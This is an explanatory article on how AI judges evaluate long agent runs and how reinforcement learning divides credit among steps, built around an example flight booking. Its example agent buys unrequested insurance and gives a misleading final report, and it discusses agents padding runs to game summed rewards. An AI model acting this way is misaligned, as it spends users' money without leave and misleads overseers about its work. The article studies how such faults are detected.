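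About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by various models. The researchers made the rest by adding faults. Some faults follow fixed rules, such as dropping the user's budget or repeating a failed call unchanged. For others, a model rewrote the agent's messages in a high-scoring run but not the tool calls or their results. In Ms Ito's booking, this might produce a closing message that gives the date as 15 May when the log shows 14 May.

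Three AI judges scored the runs, and a further AI comparison had to confirm which run in each pair was better. Two people then checked 291 of the pairs, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on refusals. The labels on the other 880 pairs come from models alone. In most groups, the better and worse runs have nearly the same average length, so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longer or shorter one.

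Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. Twelve were general language models, and three were models trained to compare answers. These 15 read both runs at once and judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because a judge may favour whichever run comes first. The other six were reward models that score each run separately. The table shows how often some of them chose the better run, where guessing would give 50%:

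| Evaluator | Average over all groups | Hard planning, several user requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scores runs separately) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 47.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of all 21. The hard planning group has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's and Gemini's scores there are consistent with guessing.

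A judge that is right 70% of the time can still help. When Qwen-Plus chose one of four attempts at each task in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the agent scored 55.1%. It scored 49.3% with random choices and would have scored 61.5% with perfect ones.

Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Some of the errors Wang and colleagues found might explain the below-chance scores. Judges sometimes rewarded unnecessary tool calls, counted a blind retry as a recovery, or held the agent to a request that the user had since changed. Always choosing the first run can't explain those scores, because a judge that did so would score exactly 50% across both orders.

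Luck may also have played a part, since few pairs can be that long. Even in the group with the longest runs, a run averages about 6,500 tokens, so a typical pair has about 13,000.

### Why comparing two runs is harder than scoring one

The longest run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must contain two runs. Accuracy fell most steeply for the language models that compared runs, and more gradually for the reward models that scored them separately. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because comparing two runs doubles the input.

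A judge comparing two runs also has to work out which parts correspond. Suppose two agents each take 300 steps, and the first buys insurance at the checkout at step 140, while the second reaches the checkout at step 210. If the judge reads the first run and then the second, the two checkout pages are 370 steps apart.

But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because different models did the comparing and the separate scoring. Grouping runs by turns instead of tokens also changes the results. The language models' average rose from 60.2% on runs of 1 to 5 turns to 65.8% on runs of 31 turns or more, while the separate scorers fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. Judges may therefore have more trouble with a few very long tool outputs than with many short steps.

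Comparing runs also takes more reading than scoring them. To rank eight runs by score, a judge reads each run once. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 comparisons, so the judge reads each run 14 times.

### Finding one step in a longer run

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find the decisive error in a failed run. Its method divides the log into segments. A model reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the others, notes which steps use earlier information, and looks for errors and their effects. It then chooses the decisive error from the steps it has collected.

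On Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, the method with GLM-5.2 found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.7% of runs. Accuracy fell from 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps, which was still better than the seven other methods tested.

Some of this drop would occur even if the model understood long runs well, because it has more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a 10-step run and 1% in a 100-step run. The official answers for long runs may also be less certain, since people often disagree about the decisive step, as they did in LongRCA Bench. Neither explanation applies to Plan-RewardBench's comparisons, where a judge always has two options.

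A judge that read the whole log at once found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, but it came within three steps in 68.5%, close to DeFA's 71.7%. This simpler method may be good enough for a person deciding where to start reading, but a training method that penalises one particular step needs the exact step.

### Testing whether a judge prefers longer runs

If a judge favours long runs, an agent trained on its verdicts will learn to add steps. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test for this bias. The tester takes a correct run, adds redundant copies of its steps, and asks the judge to choose between the original and the padded version, presenting them in both orders. The share of times the judge chooses the padded run measures its bias.

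A tester could pad the run for Ms Ito's booking by having the agent open the confirmation page five more times. Repeating the payment would spoil the test, because it would make the run worse for a reason other than its length.

BabelJudge defines this test but reports no results for agent runs. It tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on text answers padded with repeated sentences. The judge chose the padded answer in 7.5% of 40 English trials and 25% of 40 Hindi trials. Exact repetition is easy to spot, so a judge could pass the test and still reward an agent for adding plausible but pointless checks.

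### Whether newer models do better

Plan-RewardBench's judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results from its length test for newer models. DeFA used the more recent GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, but no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it reports results by run length only for GLM-5.2.

The best evidence on newer models comes from OSWorld-Pro, where Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as judges. The average input was 144,566 tokens, more than four times the 32,000 tokens at which several of Plan-RewardBench's judges did worse than chance. The best judge still recognised completed subgoals almost as well as a person. So a judge can work well past 32,000 tokens, although these judges read one run at a time and answered narrower questions than Plan-RewardBench's did. The published scores are averages over runs of all lengths,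 which could hide a drop on the longest ones.

### Fitting 300 steps into a judge

Suppose Ms Ito's booking is part of a 300-step run, and the insurance appears only on a checkout page at step 140. A developer can present this run to a judge in several ways.

OSWorld-Pro's figures give a rough idea of the cost. Its runs average 55.1 steps, so each step, with its screenshot, reasoning and action, takes about 2,600 input tokens. A run of 300 steps would take about 787,000. The published totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, costs 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens. The table shows only the cost of input:

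| What the judge gets | What it can miss | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Details buried in the log | 787,000 | $3.15 |
| The last 30 steps | The checkout page at step 140 | 79,000 | $0.31 |
| A 100-token summary of each step | Anything the summaries omit | 817,000, including writing the summaries | $3.27 |
| Chunks of 50 steps | Connections between chunks | At least 787,000 | At least $3.15 |
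| Evidence retrieved for each criterion | Problems that no criterion covers | At least 787,000 | At least $3.15 |

Judging everything at once would cost about $4.50 per verdict, including output at the highest reasoning setting. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model, it would cost about 28 cents. For the 96,000 verdicts in Cui and colleagues' training experiment, the totals would be roughly $430,000 and $26,000. Luna matched the human label 91.2% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 94.1% for Sol, but it was much worse at recognising whether a step made progress.

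These estimates are probably low, because they use the price for short inputs and providers may charge more for long ones. A 300-step run may also be too large for a single request. OSWorld-Pro's longest annotated run had 149 steps, and its requests reached about 500 megabytes. Of the models Wang and colleagues tried, only the GPT-5.6 family accepted them.

Showing an AI judge only the last screens of a run is enough if the final page shows everything that matters, but a confirmation page may leave out details such as insurance. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. A judge that saw only the last screen and a text description of it was right 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. One that saw up to 48 screenshots from across the run was right 85% to 91% of the time. The two judges also had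 different instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

A developer who samples screenshots for an AI judge has to choose between more screenshots and sharper ones. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5 mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% of the time with 192 blurred ones. But if the checkout page appears in only one step of a 300-step run, 16 evenly spaced screenshots would have only about a 5% chance of including it. With 192 screenshots the chance is 64%, though the judge may not be able to read the price.

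Removing the steps altogether is even riskier. Mohammadi tested a judge that saw only the request and the final reply. When the same model checked every step, it caught all the faults of the four types that left the reply unchanged, and it flagged none of 100 clean runs.

Summarizing a log saves money only if a cheaper model writes the summaries, because some model still has to read every step. With Luna summarizing and Sol judging, the input would cost about 28 cents. A summary can leave out the agent's claims, as in Cui and colleagues' verifier, but if it describes step 140 only as "completed checkout", the judge can't find out about the insurance.

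**Chunks.** A judge given only steps 101 to 150 has the insurance in its input but may lack what the user asked for at step 1, so every chunk should come with the original request and any later changes to it. Deng and colleagues add summaries of the other segments for a similar reason. When they removed the segments and had the model analyse the whole log at once, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Their full method averaged 8.7 model calls per run and reads each segment several times, so it would cost more than the minimum in the table.

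Judging one step at a time can be far more expensive. If the judge rereads the whole log after each of 300 steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 steps in total. At Sol's prices, the input would cost about $470, although providers often discount repeated text.

**Evidence for each criterion.** The Universal Verifier chooses screenshots as evidence for each criterion. It has to examine every screenshot first, so this doesn't reduce how much it reads. It also still needs its separate search for side effects to find the insurance.

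### When several votes help

A developer can also ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of runs, and half of those mistakes are on runs that fool every judge. The majority of three judges is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and extra votes cannot reduce this below 10%. Voting can also increase the error rate on difficult cases. If each judge independently misses the insurance 60% of the time, the majority of three will miss it 64.8% of the time.

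Judges are likely to share mistakes when they use the same evidence. If a summary omits the insurance, three judges who read it will all pass the run. In the phone study, Wang and colleagues found cases that nearly every judging method got wrong. They also found that one model tended to reject good runs and another tended to accept bad ones. Combining such models should help more than asking either one repeatedly.

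Running the same judge again may change little. In early OSWorld-Pro tests, a judge's average score varied by no more than 0.6% across three attempts, though individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Repetition is more useful when a judge's choices depend on something irrelevant, such as which run comes first. BabelJudge's small model gave different verdicts on 37% of English pairs when their order was swapped, so KC recommends judging each pair in both orders.

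*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao et al., 2026) used votes to help locate the agent responsible for a failure. One model proposed an answer, then several copies of it with different instructions reviewed that answer and voted. Accuracy rose from 35.7% with one reviewer to 69.1% with three, but using five or seven didn't consistently improve it further. Voting alone doesn't account for the whole gain, because the researchers also trained the original model on the reviewers' feedback before measuring its accuracy. The reviewers had all seen the same proposed answer, so their votes weren't independent. The models, which included Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, were also old.

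When the verdicts select training data, a developer may want to accept a run only if all three judges accept it, which lets through fewer failures but discards more successful runs. Suppose each judge independently accepts 80% of successful runs and 20% of failures. A majority vote accepts 89.6% of the successes and 10.4% of the failures, while a unanimous vote accepts 51.2% of the successes and 0.8% of the failures. If the judges shared mistakes, more failures would pass the unanimous vote.

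Having GPT-5.6 Sol read the 300-step log three times would cost about $13. The developer may learn more for the same money by giving each judge different evidence, such as the list of actions, the pages that show a price, or the final state of the booking.

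## Dividing credit among the agent's actions

Once a run has a verdict, the training method still has to determine how much each action contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. The simplest approach is to give every action the same credit.

### The same credit for every step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-based method behind the earlier examples, does this. It gives run i the advantage

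A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Those examples left out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of the method do. Suppose the agent attempts Ms Ito's booking four times, and a checker that tests only the date and the email gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so with the division included, each passing run gets +1 and each failing run gets -1.

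If the run that bought insurance is one of the two that passed, each of its twelve steps gets +1, including the purchase. Every step of a failed run gets -1, even a correct date change.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one run in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get -0.38 each. This helps an agent learn from an occasional success at a hard task, but if the evaluator passed that run by mistake, the mistake produces the largest update in the group.

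### Why the signal weakens in longer runs

Some of these errors cancel out over many runs. If insurance has no effect on the checker's verdict, and the agent buys it as often in good attempts as in bad ones, the pushes for and against buying it balance. But this can take a large number of runs. Suppose one choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Counting successes alone, it would take about 200 runs with each option for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the choice raised the chance only to 51%, it would take about 20,000 runs with each.

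In a long run, most choices are of the second kind. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, roughly estimates that at 100 turns the signal for each action is about 100 times noisier than in a single-turn task. But Zhang also writes that no multiplier based on length alone holds in every case, which seems the safer claim. A single payment can decide the outcome of a 300-step run, and the signal about that payment may be fairly strong, but the other 299 steps still receive the same update.

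Long tasks also produce more groups in which every run fails, which leaves every advantage in the group at zero. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any mistake makes the run fail, all eight attempts at a 300-step task would fail in about two-thirds of groups, and the model would learn nothing from the 2,400 steps in each of those groups.

The mistake that ruins a run may also come well before the end. In a pilot study for *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewound failed tool-use runs and found that 95% were still unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% after going back four. An update that penalized only the last few actions would usually miss the mistake.

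Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to July 2026 and groups their methods by how they calculate credit:

| Family | How it estimates a step's credit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Counts successes among several continuations | Needs many extra or matching runs |
| Temporal difference | Learns to predict success and measures how the prediction changes | One bad prediction distorts others |
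| Language-model critic | Has a model read the run and assess each step | The model may overrate its own work |
| Game-theoretic | Averages the step's effect over many combinations of steps | The number of combinations doubles with each step |
| Information-theoretic | Measures how much the step raises the log-probability of success | Needs a reliable estimate of that probability |

The game-theoretic calculation would cover 4,096 combinations for Ms Ito's twelve steps, and researchers can only sample from the combinations for longer runs.

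### Restarting from the middle of a run

To find out what a step was worth, a developer can return to the state before it, let the agent finish the task several times, then do the same from the state after it. If K restarts from state s produce some number of successes, then

V(s) ≈ successes / K

credit for step t = V(state after t) − V(state before t)

VinePPO, a method Zhang describes, estimates values this way for mathematical solutions. The invented figures below show what ten restarts from each point in Ms Ito's run might produce. The narrow check covers only the date and the email, while the strict check also fails any run with an unrequested purchase.

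| Point in the run | Successes, narrow check | Credit | Successes, strict check | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | | 6 | |
| After steps 1–3 (searches) | 8 | +0.1 | 7 | +0.1 |
| After step 4 (wrong record) | 7 | -0.1 | 6 | -0.1 |
| After step 5 (goes back) | 8 | +0.1 | 7 | +0.1 |
| After steps 6–8 (sets the date) | 9 | +0.1 | 8 | +0.1 |
| After step 9 (insurance) | 9 | 0 | 3 | -0.5 |
| After step 10 (pays) | 9 | 0 | 0 | -0.3 |
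| After step 11 (emails the ticket) | 10 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 12 (reports) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the strict check, most of the blame goes to the insurance and some to the payment that made it final. With the narrow check, the insurance gets 0, which is better than GRPO's +1 but still doesn't discourage it. Restarts can identify which actions caused a verdict, but they can't penalize a mistake that the verdict doesn't reflect.

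The strict column also gives no credit for emailing the ticket and no blame for the misleading report, because by then nothing the agent does can change the result. A developer who wants honest reports after a failure has to reward them separately.

Ten restarts give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the credits of 0.1 in the table could easily be due to chance, though the drop at step 9 probably isn't. More restarts would help, but they take a lot of compute in long runs. Restarting ten times before every step of a 300-step run takes about 450,000 steps, or 1,500 times as many as the original run.

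The developer must also be able to restore the environment. Giving the model the log up to step 9 restores the conversation, but it doesn't undo a payment or a changed date in the airline's database. Zhang shows that if the true state is restored and both continuations follow the same rules, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the airline has two payment forms, and the agent always chooses the one that suits the customer's card, for reasons that aren't in the log. Every run succeeds, and the log contains no evidence of what would have happened with the other form.

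### Comparing runs that reach the same state

Instead of paying for restarts, a developer can look for runs that happen to pass through the same state and then diverge. GiGPO, a method that several later papers build on, does this by grouping steps at which the agent saw the same observation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the step's advantage as

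A_step = (g − mean of the matching steps' g) / (standard deviation of the matching steps' g)

Here g is the reward the run earns from that step onwards, with later rewards usually discounted. The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Take the four attempts at Ms Ito's booking again. One never finds the booking, so it tells us nothing about the checkout page. The other three reach that page with the right date set. Ignoring the discount, their choices there get these advantages:

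| Choice at the checkout | What happens later | Narrow check: reward | Advantage | Strict check: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys insurance | The ticket reaches Ms Ito | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | -0.71 |
| Declines | The ticket reaches Ms Ito | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Declines | The ticket goes to the wrong address | 0 | -1.41 | 0 | -0.71 |

Under the strict check, declining insurance averages +0.35 and buying it gets -0.71, which correctly favors declining. Under the narrow check, declining averages -0.35 and buying gets +0.71. Buying looks better there only because one of the agents that declined later mistyped an address. A larger group would average out such accidents, and the two choices would then score equally under the narrow check.

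The method depends on states recurring. This happens often in a small simulated house, where every run starts in the same kitchen, but rarely on the open web. If only one run in the group reaches a state, the method has nothing to compare it with. States that look identical can also have different histories. For example, the checkout page looks the same whether or not the agent has already opened another passenger's record.

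Li and colleagues match more loosely, grouping recorded runs by task and recent context, and calculate how often each next tool led to success. At 49% of the decision points in their pilot, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. They then train a separate model on these comparisons, simulated comparisons, and an AI judge's opinions to estimate a tool call's value when the records contain no match.

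### Learning to predict each step's value

A process reward model can score every step without restarts or matching states. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes one that scores each decision on progress (what it achieves immediately) and promise (how well it sets up eventual success). In Ms Ito's run, opening the confirmation page again would show high promise, because the job is nearly done, but no progress.

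The model learns through temporal-difference learning, which compares its predictions before and after each step:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is any reward received at step t, which is usually zero until the run ends, and γ discounts later rewards. If the model predicts an 80% chance of success before the insurance purchase and 30% after it, then δ is -0.5 when r_t is zero and γ is 1. Training moves the earlier prediction towards the later one, so a single run provides a training signal at every step.

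The weakness is that a wrong prediction at one step misleads the step before it. *AgentPRM* therefore uses generalised advantage estimation, which also counts later changes, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

A step's credit depends entirely on the next prediction when λ is 0, and on what actually happened in the rest of the run when λ is 1. Values in between pass some of the blame for later steps back to earlier ones. In the strict column of the restart table, suppose the whole gain from steps 6 to 8 comes from step 8, where the agent sets the right date. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.5, the advantage of step 8 is 0.1 − 0.25 − 0.075, or about -0.23, because the step is blamed for the insurance the agent bought next.

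*AgentPRM* reports that its method is more than eight times as compute-efficient as other methods with a 3-billion-parameter model, across three agent tasks and several ways of sampling attempts. That figure doesn't measure how much an agent improves when it trains on the scores, which the paper examines separately.

To use step scores in training, a developer usually adds them to the verdict on the whole run:

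advantage of step t = a × (advantage of the run) + b × (score of step t)

The weights matter because AI judges mislabel many steps. A large b makes the agent learn the judge's mistakes, while a small b changes the training signal little.

### How adding up scores rewards padding

If every acceptable step earns a positive score and the agent tries to maximise the total, it can earn more by adding steps. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to each good step in Ms Ito's booking, 0.1 to each bad one (steps 4, 9, 10 and 12, as labelled earlier), and 0.6 to a harmless but pointless visit to the confirmation page.

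| Run | Steps | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean booking | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Clean booking, five pointless visits | 14 | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Insurance run | 12 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Insurance run, five pointless visits | 17 | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Padding adds 3 points to either agent's sum, and a padded run with insurance scores higher than a clean booking. An agent trained on this sum would learn to keep checking the confirmation page.

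PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that Zhang describes, takes the lowest score instead. These are the two ways of valuing a state:

sum: V(s_t) = expected value of r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

minimum: V(s_t) = expected value of the lowest of r_t, r_{t+1}, …, r_T

With the minimum, no number of good steps can make up for buying the insurance, and pointless visits lower the value of the clean booking from 0.9 to 0.6. But a mistake counts just as much if the agent repairs it. An agent that opened the wrong record at step 4, went back and then did everything right would have a minimum of 0.1, the same as the agent that bought insurance. The value returns to 0.9 once the agent has gone back, because the formula includes only the current and later steps.

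The minimum is also very sensitive to errors by the scorer. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 2% of good steps, a perfect 12-step run has a 22% chance of receiving at least one low score. For a perfect 300-step run the chance is 99.8%, so nearly every long run would look bad. Zhang suggests extending the idea from mathematics to agents' turns, but that would require a scorer far more accurate than this one, or some way to ignore isolated low scores.

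### Extra rewards that don't change the goal

Another way to prevent padding is to reward changes in the agent's position and take the reward back if it loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the conditions for this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ, that measures how promising it looks, and adds this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

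F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ is 1, the extra rewards along a run add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the terms for the states in between cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did. All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so the extra reward adds the same amount to each and doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Suppose the potential in Ms Ito's task rises by 0.25 for each of four steps: finding the booking, changing the date, paying and sending the ticket. The agent gains 0.25 when it sets the date to 14 May, loses it if it changes the date back, and regains it if it sets the 14th again, so repeating the step earns nothing extra. A simpler reward that gave 0.25 whenever the agent set the right date would encourage it to keep switching between dates. At the end of the run, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts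 the 1.0 gained from the four steps and leaves only the reward from the final verdict.

This preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. If the verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent buys insurance, a developer could lower the potential by 0.25 when the agent buys it, but the run would recover that 0.25 at the end and still score as well as the clean one. To penalize the purchase, the developer has to change the verdict.

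The guarantee also assumes that the training method credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If each step gets credit only for its own change in potential, the last step takes the entire final deduction and the earlier steps keep their bonuses. This can still work if the potential is close to the agent's real chance of success, as with the restarts, but it can teach the wrong behaviour if the potential is badly chosen.

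### Three experiments from 2026

Tao, Peng and colleagues use changes in a state's value to train search agents in *TRACE* (2026). After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given what the agent has found so far. Let d be the remaining gap, calculated as the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for a tool call is

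credit = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Halving the gap gives a credit of 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A search that finds nothing new gets about 0. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra searches can't inflate it.

A search may produce only a link, and the answer becomes likely when the agent opens the page. To share credit with the search, the method gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If the search earns 0, opening the page earns 0.69 and the next call earns 0, the search gets 0.23 and the page visit gets 0.28 after averaging. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging removes the exact cancellation that ruled out padding.

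*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces GACA, which mixes the advantage of the whole run with the advantage from matching states:

A = (1 − λ) × A_run + λ × A_step

The weight λ is at least 0.5 and rises when the agent's response was surprising, meaning the model gave it a low probability compared with its other responses in the run. The idea is that surprising responses tend to occur where the agent had real alternatives. In the narrow-check example, the insurance gets +1 from the whole run and +0.71 from the comparison at the checkout, so any mixture of the two encourages it.

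In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its own important steps. When the log gets too long for the model, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that provided crucial evidence. Training multiplies the run's advantage at each cited turn by a weight. The weight is largest if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite a similar turn. If both successful and failed runs cite one, the method removes the bonus. If at least two failed runs and no successful ones do, the turn gets a stronger penalty.

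The table shows success rates in percent. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, WebShop of simulated shopping, and BrowseComp-Plus of questions that require repeated searches in a fixed collection of documents:

| Method | Test | Model | GRPO | Strongest other method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
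| GACA | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| GACA | WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

The two sets of BrowseComp-Plus scores aren't comparable. Yin and colleagues trained on 747 of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 83, while Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions. With 83 test questions, a gain of 5.6 points is about five more correct answers.

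Most of the improvement in TRACE comes from ordinary outcome rewards. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2%, training it with outcome rewards alone (GRPO) raised this to 30.0%, and adding credit for each turn contributed another 5.6 points. The formula for that credit mattered less than how far it looked ahead. Using raw changes in log-probability instead of ratios still gave 32.4%, but the longest look-ahead tested lowered the score to 28.9%, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

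GACA's baseline results come from other papers with different training settings, and the strongest WebShop baseline allowed 30 steps instead of 15, so the comparisons within the paper are more informative. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with credit for the whole run alone, 84.6% with credit from matching states alone, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. GACA reached 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled its weights among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps received which weights. But these figures are probably each version's peak, since the researchers evaluated the model every five updates and reported the highest result.

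Self-Credit's results suggest that an agent's judgment of its own work is unreliable unless something checks it. When Yin and colleagues kept the citations but removed the comparison across runs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, below the 32.1% scored by a rival method that used summaries without citations. Without the penalty for turns that only failed runs cited, the same model scored 26.5%, searching too much and failing to settle on an answer.

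The three papers also give conflicting evidence about GiGPO. It beat GRPO by 14 points in the ALFWorld results that the GACA paper quotes. But it did worse than GRPO with both models in Tao and colleagues' search tasks, and it scored 13.3% against GRPO's 34.3% in Yin and colleagues' test on GAIA's research questions. A likely reason is that states recur often in ALFWorld's simulated house but rarely during a web search.

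### How far the tests are from real work

The runs in these experiments are all far shorter than several hundred steps. ALFWorld runs last at most 50 steps, and WebShop runs at most 15. Tao and colleagues allowed up to 60 tool calls in training, and the agents that Yin and colleagues trained with Self-Credit averaged 38 or 39 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang writes that researchers have tested most credit-assignment methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, although software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

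Unlike the agent handling Ms Ito's booking, search agents mostly read, so they can rarely buy, delete or send anything. TRACE also needs a short correct answer whose probability it can measure, and Tao and colleagues doubt that the approach would carry over directly to long outputs, such as a change to several files of code. Even if the booking had a suitable answer, such as "14 May", buying the insurance wouldn't make that answer less probable, so the purchase would get no blame.

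Zhang also checked what 42 of the papers on credit assignment report. This wasn't a random sample, so the figures describe only those papers:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole run | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| Baselines with fully matching model, data and budget | 19 |
| The added cost as a number | 21 |
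| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

The missing budgets matter because a method that uses restarts or an extra model may do better only because it uses more computing power. A fair test would give GRPO enough additional runs to use the same amount. Zhang found no paper that systematically answers whether a developer with a fixed budget should use it for more runs or more precise credit, and suspects that precise credit becomes the better choice as runs get longer.

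Repeated training runs matter because results can vary a lot by chance. In Yin and colleagues' tests, one baseline had an accuracy of 36.9% across three seeds, with a reported spread of 4.6 points. Tao and colleagues ran each of their controlled ablations only once, and they warn that small differences between them indicate only the direction of an effect.

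## Testing an evaluator before and during training

Every method of dividing credit starts from an evaluator's verdict, so a wrong verdict leads to wrong credit. Developers can measure an evaluator's errors before training begins, but the results depend on which runs it judges, and those runs change as the agent learns.

### Why precision falls on harder tasks

The GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues tested on web runs had about 83% recall and 70% precision. Suppose a judge gets those results on 1,000 runs of which 30% succeeded, and a developer then uses it on harder tasks, where the agent succeeds only 5% of the time:

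| | 30% of runs succeed | 5% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 300 | 50 |
| Successes the judge accepts (83%) | 249 | 42 |
| Failed runs | 700 | 950 |
| Failures the judge accepts (about 15%) | 107 | 145 |
| Precision | 249 / 356 = 70% | 42 / 187 = 22% |

On the harder tasks, nearly four in five of the runs the judge accepts are failures, although its error rates haven't changed.

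In reinforcement learning, what matters more is how differently the judge treats successes and failures. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, express this as

expected reward = false positive rate + J × true result

J = recall − false positive rate

The true result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This judge's J is 0.68 at any success rate. J would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often.

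The formula assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a run succeeded. Errors also have more influence when successes are rare. If the agent attempts each of the harder tasks eight times, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. With correct verdicts, the model would learn nothing from such a group. But this judge accepts at least one of the eight failures in about 73% of those groups, and training then makes that failure more likely. These updates tend to cancel out over many groups if the mistakes are random, but they add up if the judge always accepts the same kind of failure.

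### What planted faults can reveal

A judge can have high recall because it flags most runs, so Mohammadi measures paired discrimination. One 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its F1 was still 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs had faults, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check every step did much better on the agent's actions, but it rarely checked the final message. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the end of 50 correct runs, using four different sentences. The judge flagged one sentence all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases combined. One final message included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Such a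 judge might check every step of Ms Ito's booking and still accept a closing claim that the agent had reserved her a window seat.

The judge's instructions also mattered. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step had a paired discrimination of 0.69 when told to judge only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi also had a model handle 60 support requests, and a set of rules found faults in 13 of the runs, all cases where the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with replies that sounded as though the agent had resolved the problem, and none of the planted early stops ended that way. A developer therefore needs to include real failures in the test as well.

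### A test to run before training

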